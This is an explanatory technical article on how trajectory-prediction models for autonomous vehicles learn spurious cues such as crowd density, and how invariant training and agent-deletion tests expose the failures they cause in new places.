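# Spurious correlations in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles: traffic density, local driving conventions and failures in new places

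## What trajectory prediction does and how it is scored

Trajectory prediction, also called motion forecasting, is the task of forecasting where road users will be over the next few seconds from their recent movements, the movements of those around them and a map of the road. A self-driving car that is about to turn across oncoming traffic, for example, needs to estimate where the oncoming cars will be when it reaches their lane. Most current methods are machine-learning models fitted to recordings of real traffic, often from several cities. These models can go wrong in a new place in two ways, which have different remedies. They can rely on a cue that merely accompanied certain movements in the recordings, such as how crowded the street was, or they can carry over a driving habit that was real where the recordings were made but differs elsewhere, such as which side of the road people drive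 on or the usual gap between cars.

In trajectory prediction, an agent is any road user in a scene, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. The target agent is the one whose path the model forecasts.

*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) describes the software of an automated vehicle as typically a chain of modules, including perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of agents with positions, speeds and headings. Prediction estimates where each agent will go, and planning uses those estimates to choose the vehicle's own path.

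The planner needs several possible futures because the same past motion can lead to more than one. A driver nearing a junction may go straight on or turn left, and for a second or two the car moves the same way in either case. A model that had to give one answer with the smallest average error would predict a path between the two that no driver takes, perhaps over the kerb. The planner also needs to know how likely each future is. If an oncoming car has a 2% chance of turning across the autonomous vehicle's path, the autonomous vehicle can carry on and keep enough room to brake, but if the chance is 50%, it should slow down now.

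### One scene through a model

In an example scene, a car (the target agent) approaches a junction with a second car coming the other way, a pedestrian near the crossing and three parked cars. In the public dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, documented on its *Motion* page, the model receives eleven states for each agent, ten from the past second and one from the current moment. Each state contains the agent's position, size, heading and velocity, according to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the dataset. The model also receives the state of the traffic lights and a map, which uses lines and outlines to represent lanes, road edges, stop signs and crossings.

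An encoder then compresses each agent's history into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and does the same for the pieces of the map. Ettinger and colleagues' baseline model encoded histories with an LSTM, a network that reads the samples one after another.

Next comes a step that relates the agents to each other and to the road. In most current models this step is attention. For the target agent *i*, the network computes a relevance score for every element *j* of the scene, converts the scores into positive weights *α_ij* that sum to one, and updates the target's vector with the weighted sum

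Σ_j *α_ij* *v_j*

where *v_j* is a vector computed from element *j*. The oncoming car may get a large weight and the parked cars small ones. The standard formula for the weights never yields exactly zero, so the parked cars contribute something to the forecast even if they have no bearing on what the driver does. The four established models that Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, put through a set of robustness tests are all transformers, networks built mainly from attention. They range from 1.5 million to 27.2 million adjustable parameters.

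Finally, a decoder turns the updated vector into paths. Waymo's task, as described in *MotionLM* (2023), requires six trajectories for each target agent, with a likelihood for each. Each trajectory covers eight seconds at ten samples per second, or 80 points. Ettinger and colleagues trained their decoder with a "min-of-k" loss, which penalises only the predicted path closest to the one the agent took. This leaves the other five free to cover other possibilities, so the six do not collapse into one average path.

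Forecasts made separately for each agent can conflict. For example, the most likely paths of two cars may lead into the same gap. Waymo therefore has a second task that requires joint forecasts for two interacting agents. Ettinger and colleagues found that on this task, a simple model trained on pairs had an average error of 3.81 m over eight seconds, compared with 4.16 m for one trained on single agents.

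### Measuring the error

The standard scores are distances in metres. Let *y_t* be the true position at time step *t*, *x_t* the forecast position, and *T* the last step. The average displacement error (ADE) of one forecast is the mean distance over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end:

ADE = (1/*T*) Σ_t ‖*x_t* − *y_t*‖

FDE = ‖*x_T* − *y_T*‖

A model that returns several forecasts is scored on the best of them. minADE is the smallest ADE in the set, and minFDE is the smallest FDE. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no forecast ends close enough to the true end point. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) sets that limit at 2 metres. Waymo's limit varies with the agent's speed and how far into the future the forecast is, and it differs between errors along the lane and errors across it, so miss rates on the two datasets are not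 comparable.

Suppose the car in the scene above turns left, and the model returns only two forecasts. Positions are in metres forward and metres to the left.

| Time | True position | Forecast A, straight on (probability 0.9) | Error of A | Forecast B, left turn (probability 0.1) | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 m | (5, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | 1 m | (10, 1.5) | 0.5 m |
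| 3 s | (12, 4) | (15, 0) | 5 m | (12, 5) | 1 m |

Forecast A has an ADE of (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2 m and an FDE of 5 m. Forecast B has an ADE of 0.5 m and an FDE of 1 m. The model's minADE is therefore 0.5 m, its minFDE is 1 m, and the case does not count as a miss under the 2-metre limit. These scores are good, even though the model gave a probability of 0.9 to the path that the car did not take. Swapping the two probabilities would not change any of the three scores, but it would make a great difference to a planner.

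The same gap appears on real leaderboards. Wilson and colleagues reproduce the December 2022 standings for their dataset. BANet, that year's competition winner, had a minFDE of 1.36 m when scored on the best of six forecasts and 4.61 m when scored on only one. Its miss rate rose from 19% to 60%. Another entry, QML, had the lowest minADE of the six entries listed when scored on six forecasts, but the highest minFDE when scored on one.

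Some scores take the probabilities into account. Brier-minFDE adds (1 − *p*)² to the minFDE, where *p* is the probability the model gave its best forecast. In the example it comes to 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, and with the probabilities swapped it would be 1.01. The penalty cannot exceed 1, so a few metres of distance outweigh it. Waymo's main score, mean average precision (mAP), is stricter about ranking. It counts a confident wrong forecast as a false positive, and averages the result over eight shapes of path so that rare U-turns count as much as driving straight. Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of forecasts their baseline could return. The minADE improved with every added forecast, while the mAP peaked at three forecasts for the shorter horizons and at six for the eight-second horizon. Waymo's motion prediction challenge ranks entries by a variant called soft mAP, then by miss rate. Much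 of the research literature still reports minADE and minFDE first.

Distance error is also a poor measure of how dangerous a wrong forecast is. Using a simple baseline that looks up similar past tracks, Wilson and colleagues measured a minFDE of 1.31 m for pedestrians and 5.87 m for vehicles. The pedestrian error is smaller because pedestrians move slowly, but they note that a small error about a pedestrian can matter more than a large one about a car. All of these scores also come from replayed recordings, where nobody reacts to the forecast, whereas in a closed-loop test the vehicle acts on its forecasts and the scene responds.

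### The public datasets

Most published results rest on a handful of datasets.

| Dataset | Places | Size | Observed, then forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | San Francisco, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Seattle, Detroit | 103,354 segments of 20 s (574 hours) | 1 s, then 8 s |
| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s (763 hours) | 5 s, then 6 s |
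| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 s (5.5 hours) | 2 s, then 6 s |
| ETH-UCY (pedestrians) | Zurich, Cyprus | five scenes filmed from above | 3.2 s, then 4.8 s |

The two large datasets, Waymo and Argoverse 2, were recorded entirely in American cities. Waymo's covers six cities, according to its website, and Argoverse 2 was recorded by the test fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company. *CAMNet* (2025) describes the restriction to American cities as a limitation of Argoverse 2, partly because roundabouts are rarer there than in European cities. nuScenes is far smaller, but traffic in its two cities drives on opposite sides of the road, and *nuScenes* (2019) presents this contrast as deliberate. ETH-UCY combines two older collections of recordings of people walking through public spaces. It is much smaller than the other datasets and contains little motor traffic, but it is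 still a common test for pedestrian models.

All three driving datasets contain a larger share of difficult moments than ordinary driving does. On most stretches of road, cars go straight at a steady speed, and a model learns little from that. Waymo's researchers therefore searched their logs for merges, unprotected turns and close encounters. Wilson and colleagues scored each track for how unusual it was and kept those with high scores, and the nuScenes team picked its scenes by hand. The error over an average kilometre is therefore probably lower than the error measured on these datasets.

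### Pooled training and random splits

The usual way to train on such data is to merge the recordings from all places and adjust the model until its average error over the whole pool is as small as possible. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. If *n_e* of the *n* examples come from place *e*, and *R_e* is the average error there, the quantity to minimise is

*R* = Σ_e (*n_e*/*n*) *R_e*

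A city that supplies 80% of the examples has 80% of the weight in *R*. A rule that works moderately well everywhere can therefore have the same *R* as one that works very well in the largest city and badly in the smallest, in which case the training objective does not favor the first.

Test scenarios often come from the same pool as training scenarios. Wilson and colleagues split Argoverse 2 at random, with 80% of the scenarios for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. They note that many scenarios may take place at the same intersection. If an intersection supplies five scenarios, the chance that a test scenario has none of the other four in the training set is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. Nearly every test scenario from such an intersection therefore shows a place that was also in the training data, with the same lanes, signals and local drivers. If the model has memorised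 something peculiar to that place, its test score goes up.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to an assumption made throughout machine learning, that the data for training, testing and use are drawn independently from the same distribution. The paper adds that this assumption seldom holds in practice. Splitting a dataset at random makes it true for the test set but does not account for the conditions in which the model will be used. The mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives is called distribution shift.

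Navarro and colleagues measured how much the choice of split matters. They trained five models on about 45,000 Waymo scenarios: the four transformers and a simple reference model that receives only the target's own track. With a random split, the average minFDE was 0.6% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes, which resemble the training data. With unfamiliar road layouts in the test set, it was 13% higher. The unfamiliar layouts do not seem to have been harder, because they were mostly plain, straight corridors and the reference model did about 5% better on them. The four transformers, which also use the map and the neighbours, did between 8% and 37% worse.

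The top of that range warrants some caution because it comes from a model called AutoBot, and each model was trained only once per split. When Schumann and colleagues trained four models nine times each on different random divisions of Argoverse 2, AutoBot's results varied widely from run to run. Small differences between models on a leaderboard may therefore also be noise.

A more informative test keeps a whole location out of training. Researchers who use ETH-UCY often train on all scenes but one and test on the remaining scene, and Yandex's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* competition also split its driving data by location. Holding out a city in Argoverse 2 would measure how well a model predicts in an unfamiliar American city, but not how well it predicts in a country with many roundabouts.

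### Spurious features and shortcuts

A commuter who never reads the timetable has noticed that a crowd at the stop means the bus is near. The timetable explains both, so the crowd is a spurious feature, an input that is correlated with the outcome but does not cause it. Predicting the bus from the crowd is a shortcut, a rule that relies on a spurious feature and works only as long as the correlation lasts. On market day, people stand at the stop because of the stalls, and the commuter waits for a bus that is not due. This change from ordinary weekdays is a distribution shift. Observing many more ordinary weekdays would only have made the commuter more confident in the rule.

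It is hard to tell from error scores whether a model relies on the causes of a movement or only on its correlates, because in traffic both often come from the same neighbours. Ettinger and colleagues measured a minADE of 2.63 m for vehicles when their baseline model used only the target's own history, and 1.67 m when they added interactions with other agents. Some of that gain must reflect real influence, as when a driver brakes for the car in front. Some of it may come from neighbours that do not affect the driver but indicate the type of street, and this information lowers the error just as well on test scenes from the same streets.

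## How pooled training data teaches a model shortcuts

Telling the neighbours that influence a driver from those that only indicate the type of street requires an account of what causes what in a traffic scene. Liu, Cadei and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL proposed one in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (2021), and several later papers have built on it. They sorted the variables behind an agent's observed movement into three groups and argued that training should treat each group differently.

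### Invariant variables, local styles and spurious features

Invariant variables are the physical laws that hold for everyone everywhere. A car at 50 km/h needs some distance to stop in both Boston and Singapore, so a model can learn this from one city and use it in another.

Local styles are conventions such as the side of the road people drive on and the distance they keep from each other. They affect how people move, but they vary from site to site. A model that has learned the wrong style makes inaccurate forecasts, but the forecasts should still be physically possible. For instance, it might forecast that two pedestrians will pass half a metre apart when they leave a metre.

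Liu and colleagues give sensor noise and the density of agents in the scene as examples of spurious features. Density is a debatable example, since a crowd can also slow people down. Errors from spurious features can be much larger than errors of style, because the correlation may disappear or reverse in a new place.

The account takes the form of a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. The invariant variables and the local style have arrows to the future path, but spurious features do not. Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues (2023) draw a similar graph in *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting*, but theirs includes the past path. The invariant variables and local style also have arrows to the past path, since a habit of walking fast shows in both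 paths. The past path has an arrow to the future path because where a person is now limits where they can be in five seconds.

Both papers assume their graph from general knowledge of how people move and do not infer it from data.

### Confounding and the backdoor path

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a crossroads where most of the recorded people turned left. A model trained on these recordings can learn to predict left turns from the crossroads itself, and will then be wrong at a crossroads where people turn right.

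The same thing can happen with crowding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers stop in 80% of scenes at junctions and 10% of scenes elsewhere, regardless of how many people are around. Suppose also that 90% of crowded scenes are at junctions, but only 20% of quiet ones. Drivers then stop in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73% of crowded scenes and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% of quiet scenes. A stop is about three times as likely in a crowded scene, although in this example crowding has no effect on any driver.

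In the graph, the type of place has one arrow to crowding and another to stopping. The route from crowding back to the type of place and then forward to stopping is a backdoor path: it connects the two variables, but it begins by going against an arrow. To block it, an analyst compares crowded and quiet scenes within each type of place and then averages over the types:

P(stop | do(crowded)) = Σ_k P(stop | crowded, *k*) P(*k*)

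Here *k* is the type of place, and "do(crowded)" means that someone makes the scene crowded, rather than finding it crowded. If half of all scenes are at junctions, the result is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. The calculation for quiet scenes also gives 45%, so crowding has no effect. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues apply the same adjustment to past and future trajectories. Their graph has two backdoor paths between these, one through the invariant features and one through the local style. The data doesn't record the features or the style, so their model has to estimate both.

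An ordinary prediction model estimates P(stop | crowded), which is 73%. For a model that has no information about the type of place, this is the better forecast in the places where the recordings were made, and someone who only wanted forecasts for those places would have no reason to remove the correlation. The correlation becomes a fault when the vehicle drives somewhere crowds and junctions are related differently, such as a town where people gather at market stalls in the middle of the block.

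### A worked example with two sites

The following example, also invented, is modelled on Colored MNIST, a test introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) and made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to decide whether a digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9). A random 25% of the labels are reversed, so the digit's shape gives the right answer only 75% of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green, and the colour matches the label for 90% of the images in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set.

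In the traffic version, a model has two cues for forecasting whether an approaching car will stop. The junction cue is whether the driver has to give way. This cue is right 75% of the time everywhere. Its accuracy is limited because the model cannot see what the driver has noticed or intends. The crowding cue is whether many people are nearby. Sites A and B supply equal numbers of scenes.

| Share of correct forecasts | Site A | Site B | A and B pooled | New city |
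|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction cue | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Crowding cue | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

On the pooled data, the crowding cue gives an error of 15% and the junction cue 25%, so a model trained to minimise average error learns the crowding rule. In the new city, that rule is wrong 90% of the time, while the junction rule would still be wrong 25% of the time.

A model could use both cues, but this does not help. Assume that cars stop in half of all scenes and that the two cues err independently. When the scene is crowded but the driver does not have to give way, the pooled data imply a probability of stopping of

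(0.85 × 0.25) / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) = 65%

The model therefore follows the crowding cue whenever the cues disagree. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analysed this two-cue problem with the same percentages and found the same 90% error after the reversal. They also scored the predictions with a squared loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. In the new environment, the pooled model had a loss of 0.985, compared with 0.375 for a model that used only the stable cue. A model that always gave 50:50 odds would have had a loss of 0.5.

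More data of the same kind would not help, because crowding would still be right 85% of the time. With a random split, the crowding rule would also beat the junction rule by ten percentage points on the test scenes, so a developer choosing between two models by test accuracy would pick the one that fails in the new city. Giving one site more weight would not help either, because the crowding rule's pooled accuracy would stay between 80% and 90% whatever the weights, always above the junction rule's 75%. Even a method that minimised the error at the worse of the two sites would choose crowding. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst error across sites amounts to minimising some weighted average of the sites' errors.

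The first two columns of the table give the evidence against the crowding cue, which is right 90% of the time at one site and 80% at the other. The junction cue is right 75% of the time at both. When the cues disagree as above, the probability that the car stops is 75% at site A and 57% at site B, so no single rule using both cues is best at both sites. If the model uses only the junction cue, the same rule is best at both. Arjovsky and colleagues call a set of features invariant if the same prediction rule using those features is optimal at every site. They turn this definition into a training penalty on features whose best use differs between sites. Pooling the data removes the site labels needed to apply such a penalty.

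The Colored MNIST results were close to what the arithmetic predicts. A network trained on the pooled images correctly classified 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images. A network given only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. The first network's test score is a little above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it must have made some use of the digits' shapes.

A shortcut can also distort a model's probabilities without changing which outcome it ranks as more likely. Kamath and colleagues worked through a second case, in which the stable cue is right 90% of the time and the unstable cue 80% and 75% at the two training sites. In traffic terms, the pooled model's more likely outcome now matches the junction cue in every scene. But if the driver has to give way and the street is empty, the model gives a stop a 72% probability, where the junction cue alone would give 90%.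 When the unstable cue reverses, the pooled model's loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28, while the stable rule's loss stays at 0.18. minADE and minFDE could miss this kind of error because they ignore probabilities.

### What comparing sites can and cannot reveal

Comparing sites works only if the spurious correlation differs between them. If crowding had given the right prediction 85% of the time at both A and B, it would have looked as stable as the junction cue. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that, for driving systems trained by imitation, no statistic computed from the training data can distinguish a spurious correlation from a cause if the correlation holds in every training environment. The paper therefore brings in knowledge from outside the data. It uses the time to collision, the drivable corridor and whether an object is moving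 to judge whether that object could affect the driving decision.

How researchers divide the data also matters. Two random halves of one dataset have the same correlations, so comparing them doesn't show which ones are spurious. Dividing by city may also fail if the misleading cue varies by time of day and every city has the same mixture of hours. *RiskTraf* (2026), which forecasts traffic flow rather than individual paths, cites benchmark results in which invariance methods gained little over pooled training when the division did not match the spurious correlation. It divides its own data by past speed and how full the road was, instead of by place.

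Local styles also differ between sites, which poses a harder problem. In a comparison of Boston and Singapore, the side of the road people drive on would look just as unstable as crowding, yet a model that discarded it would lose a real cause of motion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their invariance penalty tends to discard such features, and in a simulation where only the distance between pedestrians varied, the penalty alone brought no clear gain. Their account therefore needs three groups of features rather than two. Instability shows that a feature is not invariant, but deciding whether to remove it as a misleading cue or learn it separately for each place as a convention requires some knowledge of traffic.

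### Features that are consequences of the outcome

Spurious correlations can arise without a confounder. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs versions of Colored MNIST in which colour and label are correlated because of a common cause, because the label affects the colour, or because of how images were selected for the dataset. Driving data has examples of all three. A junction can cause both crowds and stops. A brake light comes on because the driver has decided to slow down. Selection can matter when a dataset's makers search their logs for unusual moments. If they keep only scenes that are crowded or contain a strange manoeuvre, strange manoeuvres will be more common in the quiet scenes they keep than in the crowded ones, even if the two were unrelated on the road.

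Arjovsky and colleagues use a small regression problem to show how strongly a consequence of the outcome can attract a model. Let *X*₁ be a cause of the outcome *Y*, and *X*₂ a measurement that depends on *Y*:

*Y* = *X*₁ + noise with variance σ²

*X*₂ = *Y* + noise with variance 1

If the variance of *X*₁ is also σ², the least-squares forecast of *Y* from both inputs puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the consequence. With σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and with σ² = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. A forecast from *X*₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both cases, so that rule carries over to a new setting. The less the known causes determine the outcome, the more a model trained on pooled data relies on other variables that correlate with it. This affects forecasts several seconds ahead, because they depend heavily on intentions that no sensor records.

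A network can also pick up shortcuts because they are easier to learn. Arjovsky and colleagues note that spurious patterns are often simpler to detect than the real ones, and that standard training tends towards simple solutions. For example, counting the people in a scene is easier than working out who has right of way from a map, the signals and the speeds of several cars.

### The noise experiment on ETH-UCY

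Liu and colleagues tested their account on ETH-UCY, the recordings of pedestrians at five sites (called eth, hotel, univ, zara1 and zara2). Chen and colleagues had already shown that these sites differ considerably. When univ is the test site, for example, the model is trained on recordings of a street and tested on recordings of a more crowded public square. It is hard to tell which of these differences mislead a model, so Liu and colleagues added a misleading feature whose strength they could control.

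The feature was a third input beside each pedestrian's two coordinates, and it stood for the level of observation noise. In a crowd, people block the camera's view of each other, so tracking becomes noisier. They also walk around each other, so their paths curve. Noise and curvature then go together although noise does not make anyone turn, and an update to the tracking software could change the relation overnight. To imitate this, the authors calculated the noise level σ_t from the path:

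γ_t = (*u*_{t+8} − *u*_t)² + (*v*_{t+8} − *v*_t)²

σ_t = α (γ_t + 1)

Here *u*_t and *v*_t are the distances moved in the two directions between consecutive samples, γ_t measures how much the velocity changes over eight samples, and α sets the strength of the feature. The coordinates stayed the same.

A person who walks steadily in a straight line has γ = 0, so the noise level σ equals α. Someone who reverses direction while walking at 1.25 m/s goes from 0.5 m per sample one way to 0.5 m the other, which gives γ = 1 and σ = 2α. With α = 8, σ is 8 for the straight walk and 16 for the reversal. With α = 16, σ is 16 for the straight walk too. A model that has learned to associate high noise with turning or slowing will therefore misinterpret an ordinary straight walk once α increases.

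As the formula is written, the feature is also more informative than real sensor noise is likely to be. The model observes eight samples and forecasts the next twelve, so the velocity eight samples after any observed one is in the part of the path to be forecast. The added input therefore depends partly on the path being predicted, just as colour depends on the label in Colored MNIST.

The authors trained on four sites with α values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and tested on the fifth, eth, with values from 1 to 64. They compared three ways of training the same network, called STGAT, and repeated each five times:

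- Ordinary pooled training (ERM).
- The counterfactual method of Chen and colleagues. The network makes one normal forecast and a second one in which a stand-in, such as uniform straight-line motion or the average of all paths, replaces the person's past path. The second forecast reflects only the surroundings. Subtracting it from the first is meant to remove the bias that comes from them.
- Liu and colleagues' own invariant training, which keeps the sites separate and adds a penalty of adjustable weight λ on rules that are not equally good at all of them.

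All three performed well up to α = 8. At α = 64, the average displacement error of the ordinary model rose to about 3.0 m, roughly three times its error within the training range, and that of the counterfactual model reached about 2.5 m. The invariant models were much less sensitive to α, and a heavier penalty reduced their sensitivity further. In one plotted example, a pedestrian's observed path was identical at every α, but as α grew, the ordinary and counterfactual models forecast that the pedestrian would abruptly slow down.

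Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues later repeated the test using Liu and colleagues' published code and added their own method, GCRL, which also learns to reconstruct the past path from its internal features. They report exact figures, shown here as average and final displacement error in metres.

| α | Ordinary (ERM) | Counterfactual | Invariant, λ = 1 | Invariant, λ = 3 | Invariant, λ = 5 | GCRL |
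|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 / 1.37 | 0.80 / 1.59 | 0.94 / 1.65 | 0.91 / 1.67 | 0.98 / 1.79 | 0.97 / 1.80 |
| 16 | 2.15 / 3.80 | 1.62 / 2.68 | 1.04 / 1.76 | 0.99 / 1.87 | 1.00 / 1.83 | 0.97 / 1.80 |
| 32 | 2.64 / 4.44 | 2.32 / 3.90 | 1.52 / 2.55 | 1.18 / 2.20 | 1.06 / 1.90 | 0.97 / 1.80 |
| 64 | 2.68 / 4.48 | 2.68 / 4.52 | 1.96 / 3.35 | 1.27 / 2.33 | 1.56 / 2.58 | 0.97 / 1.80 |

The rerun confirms the main result. It also shows that most of the increase in the ordinary model's error occurs as soon as α leaves the training range, with the average error rising from 0.80 m at α = 8 to 2.15 m at α = 16. At α = 8, the robust methods' average errors are 14% to 23% higher than the ordinary model's. The worked example shows the same trade-off, since giving up the crowding cue lowers accuracy at the familiar sites by ten points.

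Two of the original findings have weaker support. The counterfactual method still helps at moderate strengths, but at α = 64 it does no better than ordinary training. A heavier penalty is also not always better, since λ = 5 does worse than λ = 3 at the highest strength. This difference between penalties may be noise, because the table gives no spread between runs.

GCRL's constant error is impressive, but it does not show that the model has separated invariant causes from local style as its graph describes. Across five training runs on simulated data, the features meant to represent local style agreed closely (a correlation of 0.956 after rescaling), but the supposedly invariant features hardly agreed (0.049). The authors attribute this to past paths containing too little information to identify the invariant features, and say that images of the surroundings might provide enough.

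### The unmodified recordings

Liu and colleagues also trained the three versions on the original ETH-UCY data, without the added input, and tested them on the hotel site. The differences were much smaller.

| Method | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 0.536 ± 0.015 | 1.088 ± 0.039 |
| Counterfactual | 0.512 ± 0.057 | 1.029 ± 0.136 |
| Invariant | 0.457 ± 0.054 | 0.918 ± 0.098 |

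Invariant training reduced the average error by 8 cm, or 15%. The errors of the counterfactual and ordinary models differ by less than the variation between runs, and those of the invariant and counterfactual models differ by about as much as that variation. This comparison covers only one test site. Nobody knows which spurious features the original recordings contain, so the improvement cannot be traced to a particular shortcut. The result is still a better guide than the noise test to how much the method might reduce error on ordinary data, because the noise test used a deliberately misleading feature and made it up to eight times stronger than in training.

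### From pedestrians to vehicles

All of these experiments used pedestrians, and the feature Liu and colleagues manipulated was noise. A drawing in their paper shows how a model might associate crowded scenes with curved paths, but they did not vary agent density in any experiment. They expected the method to bring similar benefits for vehicles and left that to later work.

Part of that work now exists. In *CILF*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2023) apply the same division into three groups to vehicles and report lower errors in unfamiliar settings on two datasets of recorded vehicle tracks, NGSIM and INTERACTION. *CausalVAD* (2026) draws a different kind of causal graph, whose variables are the internal stages of VAD, a driving system that turns camera images into a planned path with a single network. The paper identifies a separate source of confounding in each of perception, prediction and planning.

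Neither paper tests whether standard vehicle models use neighbouring agents as causes or merely as correlates. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) examines this in recent models trained on nuScenes and Waymo data. It finds that many neighbours made the forecasts worse, and that retraining a model from a different random starting point significantly changed how it used them.

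## What happens when irrelevant road users are deleted from a scene

Deleting irrelevant road users from a scene can show whether a forecast depends on them. If a car parked at the far end of a supermarket car park has no effect on a passing driver, a model that has learned what causes the driver's movements should make the same forecast when the parked car is deleted. If the forecast changes, the parked car was affecting it for some other reason, perhaps as a clue to the type of street.

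Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, built a large test of this kind at Google and Waymo. They define it as follows. Let *X* be a scene, *Y* the path the target agent took, and *f* the true relation between scenes and paths. A change Δ*X* to the scene is non-causal if

*f*(*X* + Δ*X*) = *f*(*X*) = *Y*

A model *g* is robust if *g*(*X* + Δ*X*) = *g*(*X*) for every such change. Here, *f*(*X* + Δ*X*) is what the driver would have done in the changed scene. No recording contains this because the scene never took place, so the researchers asked people to judge it.

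### Deciding who matters

The labels cover the validation part of the Waymo dataset. The target agent is always the Waymo vehicle, because only its cameras and lidar recorded the scene. Five people watched each 20-second segment and marked as causal every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. They were told to include an agent if they were unsure.

An agent counted as causal if even one of the five annotators marked it, and 24% of the causal agents had only one vote. The rule is deliberately generous because an irrelevant agent labeled causal just stays in the scene, whereas deleting an agent who influenced the driver would spoil the test.

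The instructions excluded indirect influence. If the vehicle is behind a queue of five cars and the first car in the queue brakes, the braking may pass down the queue and eventually slow the vehicle, but the labellers only had to mark the car directly in front of it.

Even with the generous rule, on average only 13% of the agents in a scene were causal, and the share was below 30% in 93% of scenes. Causal agents were on average 28.4 m from the vehicle, compared with 49.4 m for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that this is because cyclists share the road with cars but do not keep to lanes, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

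### The deletions and the models

Every agent's record in the Waymo data has a flag for each time step that indicates whether the measurement is valid. Setting the flag to false throughout removes the agent from the model's input. Roelofs and colleagues made four altered versions of the data by removing:

- all non-causal agents
- a random selection of non-causal agents, equal in number to the causal agents in the scene
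- all static agents, meaning those that moved less than 0.1 m, whether causal or not
- all causal agents

The researchers tested three families of models. MultiPath++ has 125 million parameters and processes agents' histories with an LSTM. Scene Transformer (15 million) and Wayformer (42 million) are attention-based. The researchers trained a version of each to forecast only the Waymo vehicle. They also trained versions of MultiPath++ and Scene Transformer on all agents, including a Scene Transformer that makes joint forecasts, for a total of six models. They measured error as the minADE of six forecasts, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds.

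### Why the average error barely moved

Deleting all the non-causal agents raised the average minADE of MultiPath++ from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, or 5%. This looks like a reassuring result, but in individual scenes the error often changed by much more. Some changes were increases and others decreases, so they largely cancelled out in the average. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also calculated the average size of the change, regardless of its direction:

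Abs(Δ) = (1/*n*) Σ_i |minADE of scene *i* after deletion − minADE of scene *i* before|

| Model | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Abs(Δ) as a share of minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, trained on all agents | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
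| Scene Transformer, all agents, joint forecasts | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 34.5% |
| Scene Transformer, all agents, separate forecasts | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 26.6% |

In the first row, increases in error minus decreases come to 0.019 m per scene, and increases plus decreases come to 0.141 m. The increases therefore added 0.080 m to the average error, and the decreases cancelled 0.061 m of that. The error fell in 43% of the scenes, by an average of about 0.14 m. The average change in the other 57% was also about 0.14 m.

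A forecast that improves after irrelevant road users are deleted still fails the test, because it should not have changed. In one example, Scene Transformer missed the possibility that the vehicle would drive straight on, perhaps because of a non-causal agent ahead of it. The model included the correct path after all the non-causal agents were removed. In other scenes the improvement may be luck, since a forecast that shifts for no good reason will sometimes land closer to the recorded path.

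Deleting the non-causal agents changed the error by no more than 0.1 m in most scenes. In a small share it changed by over 1 m, and occasionally by as much as 8 m. Some of the worst forecasts were clearly wrong. In one scene, MultiPath++ forecast right turns halfway along a straight road. In another, the forecasts for a vehicle that was about to turn right no longer included a right turn.

MultiPath++ also did somewhat worse on two other metrics, with its mAP falling from 0.554 to 0.524 and its miss rate rising from 6.4% to 6.7%.

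### How many agents were deleted

The number of deleted agents made a large difference. Averaged over the six models, Abs(Δ) was:

| Deleted agents | Abs(Δ) (m) |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 |
| All non-causal | 0.131 |
| All static | 0.089 |
| Non-causal, same number as causal | 0.051 |

The models gave more weight to causal agents than to non-causal ones. When equal numbers of each are deleted, removing the causal agents changes the error nearly three times as much. The difference looks small in the top two rows because there are almost seven times as many non-causal agents as causal ones.

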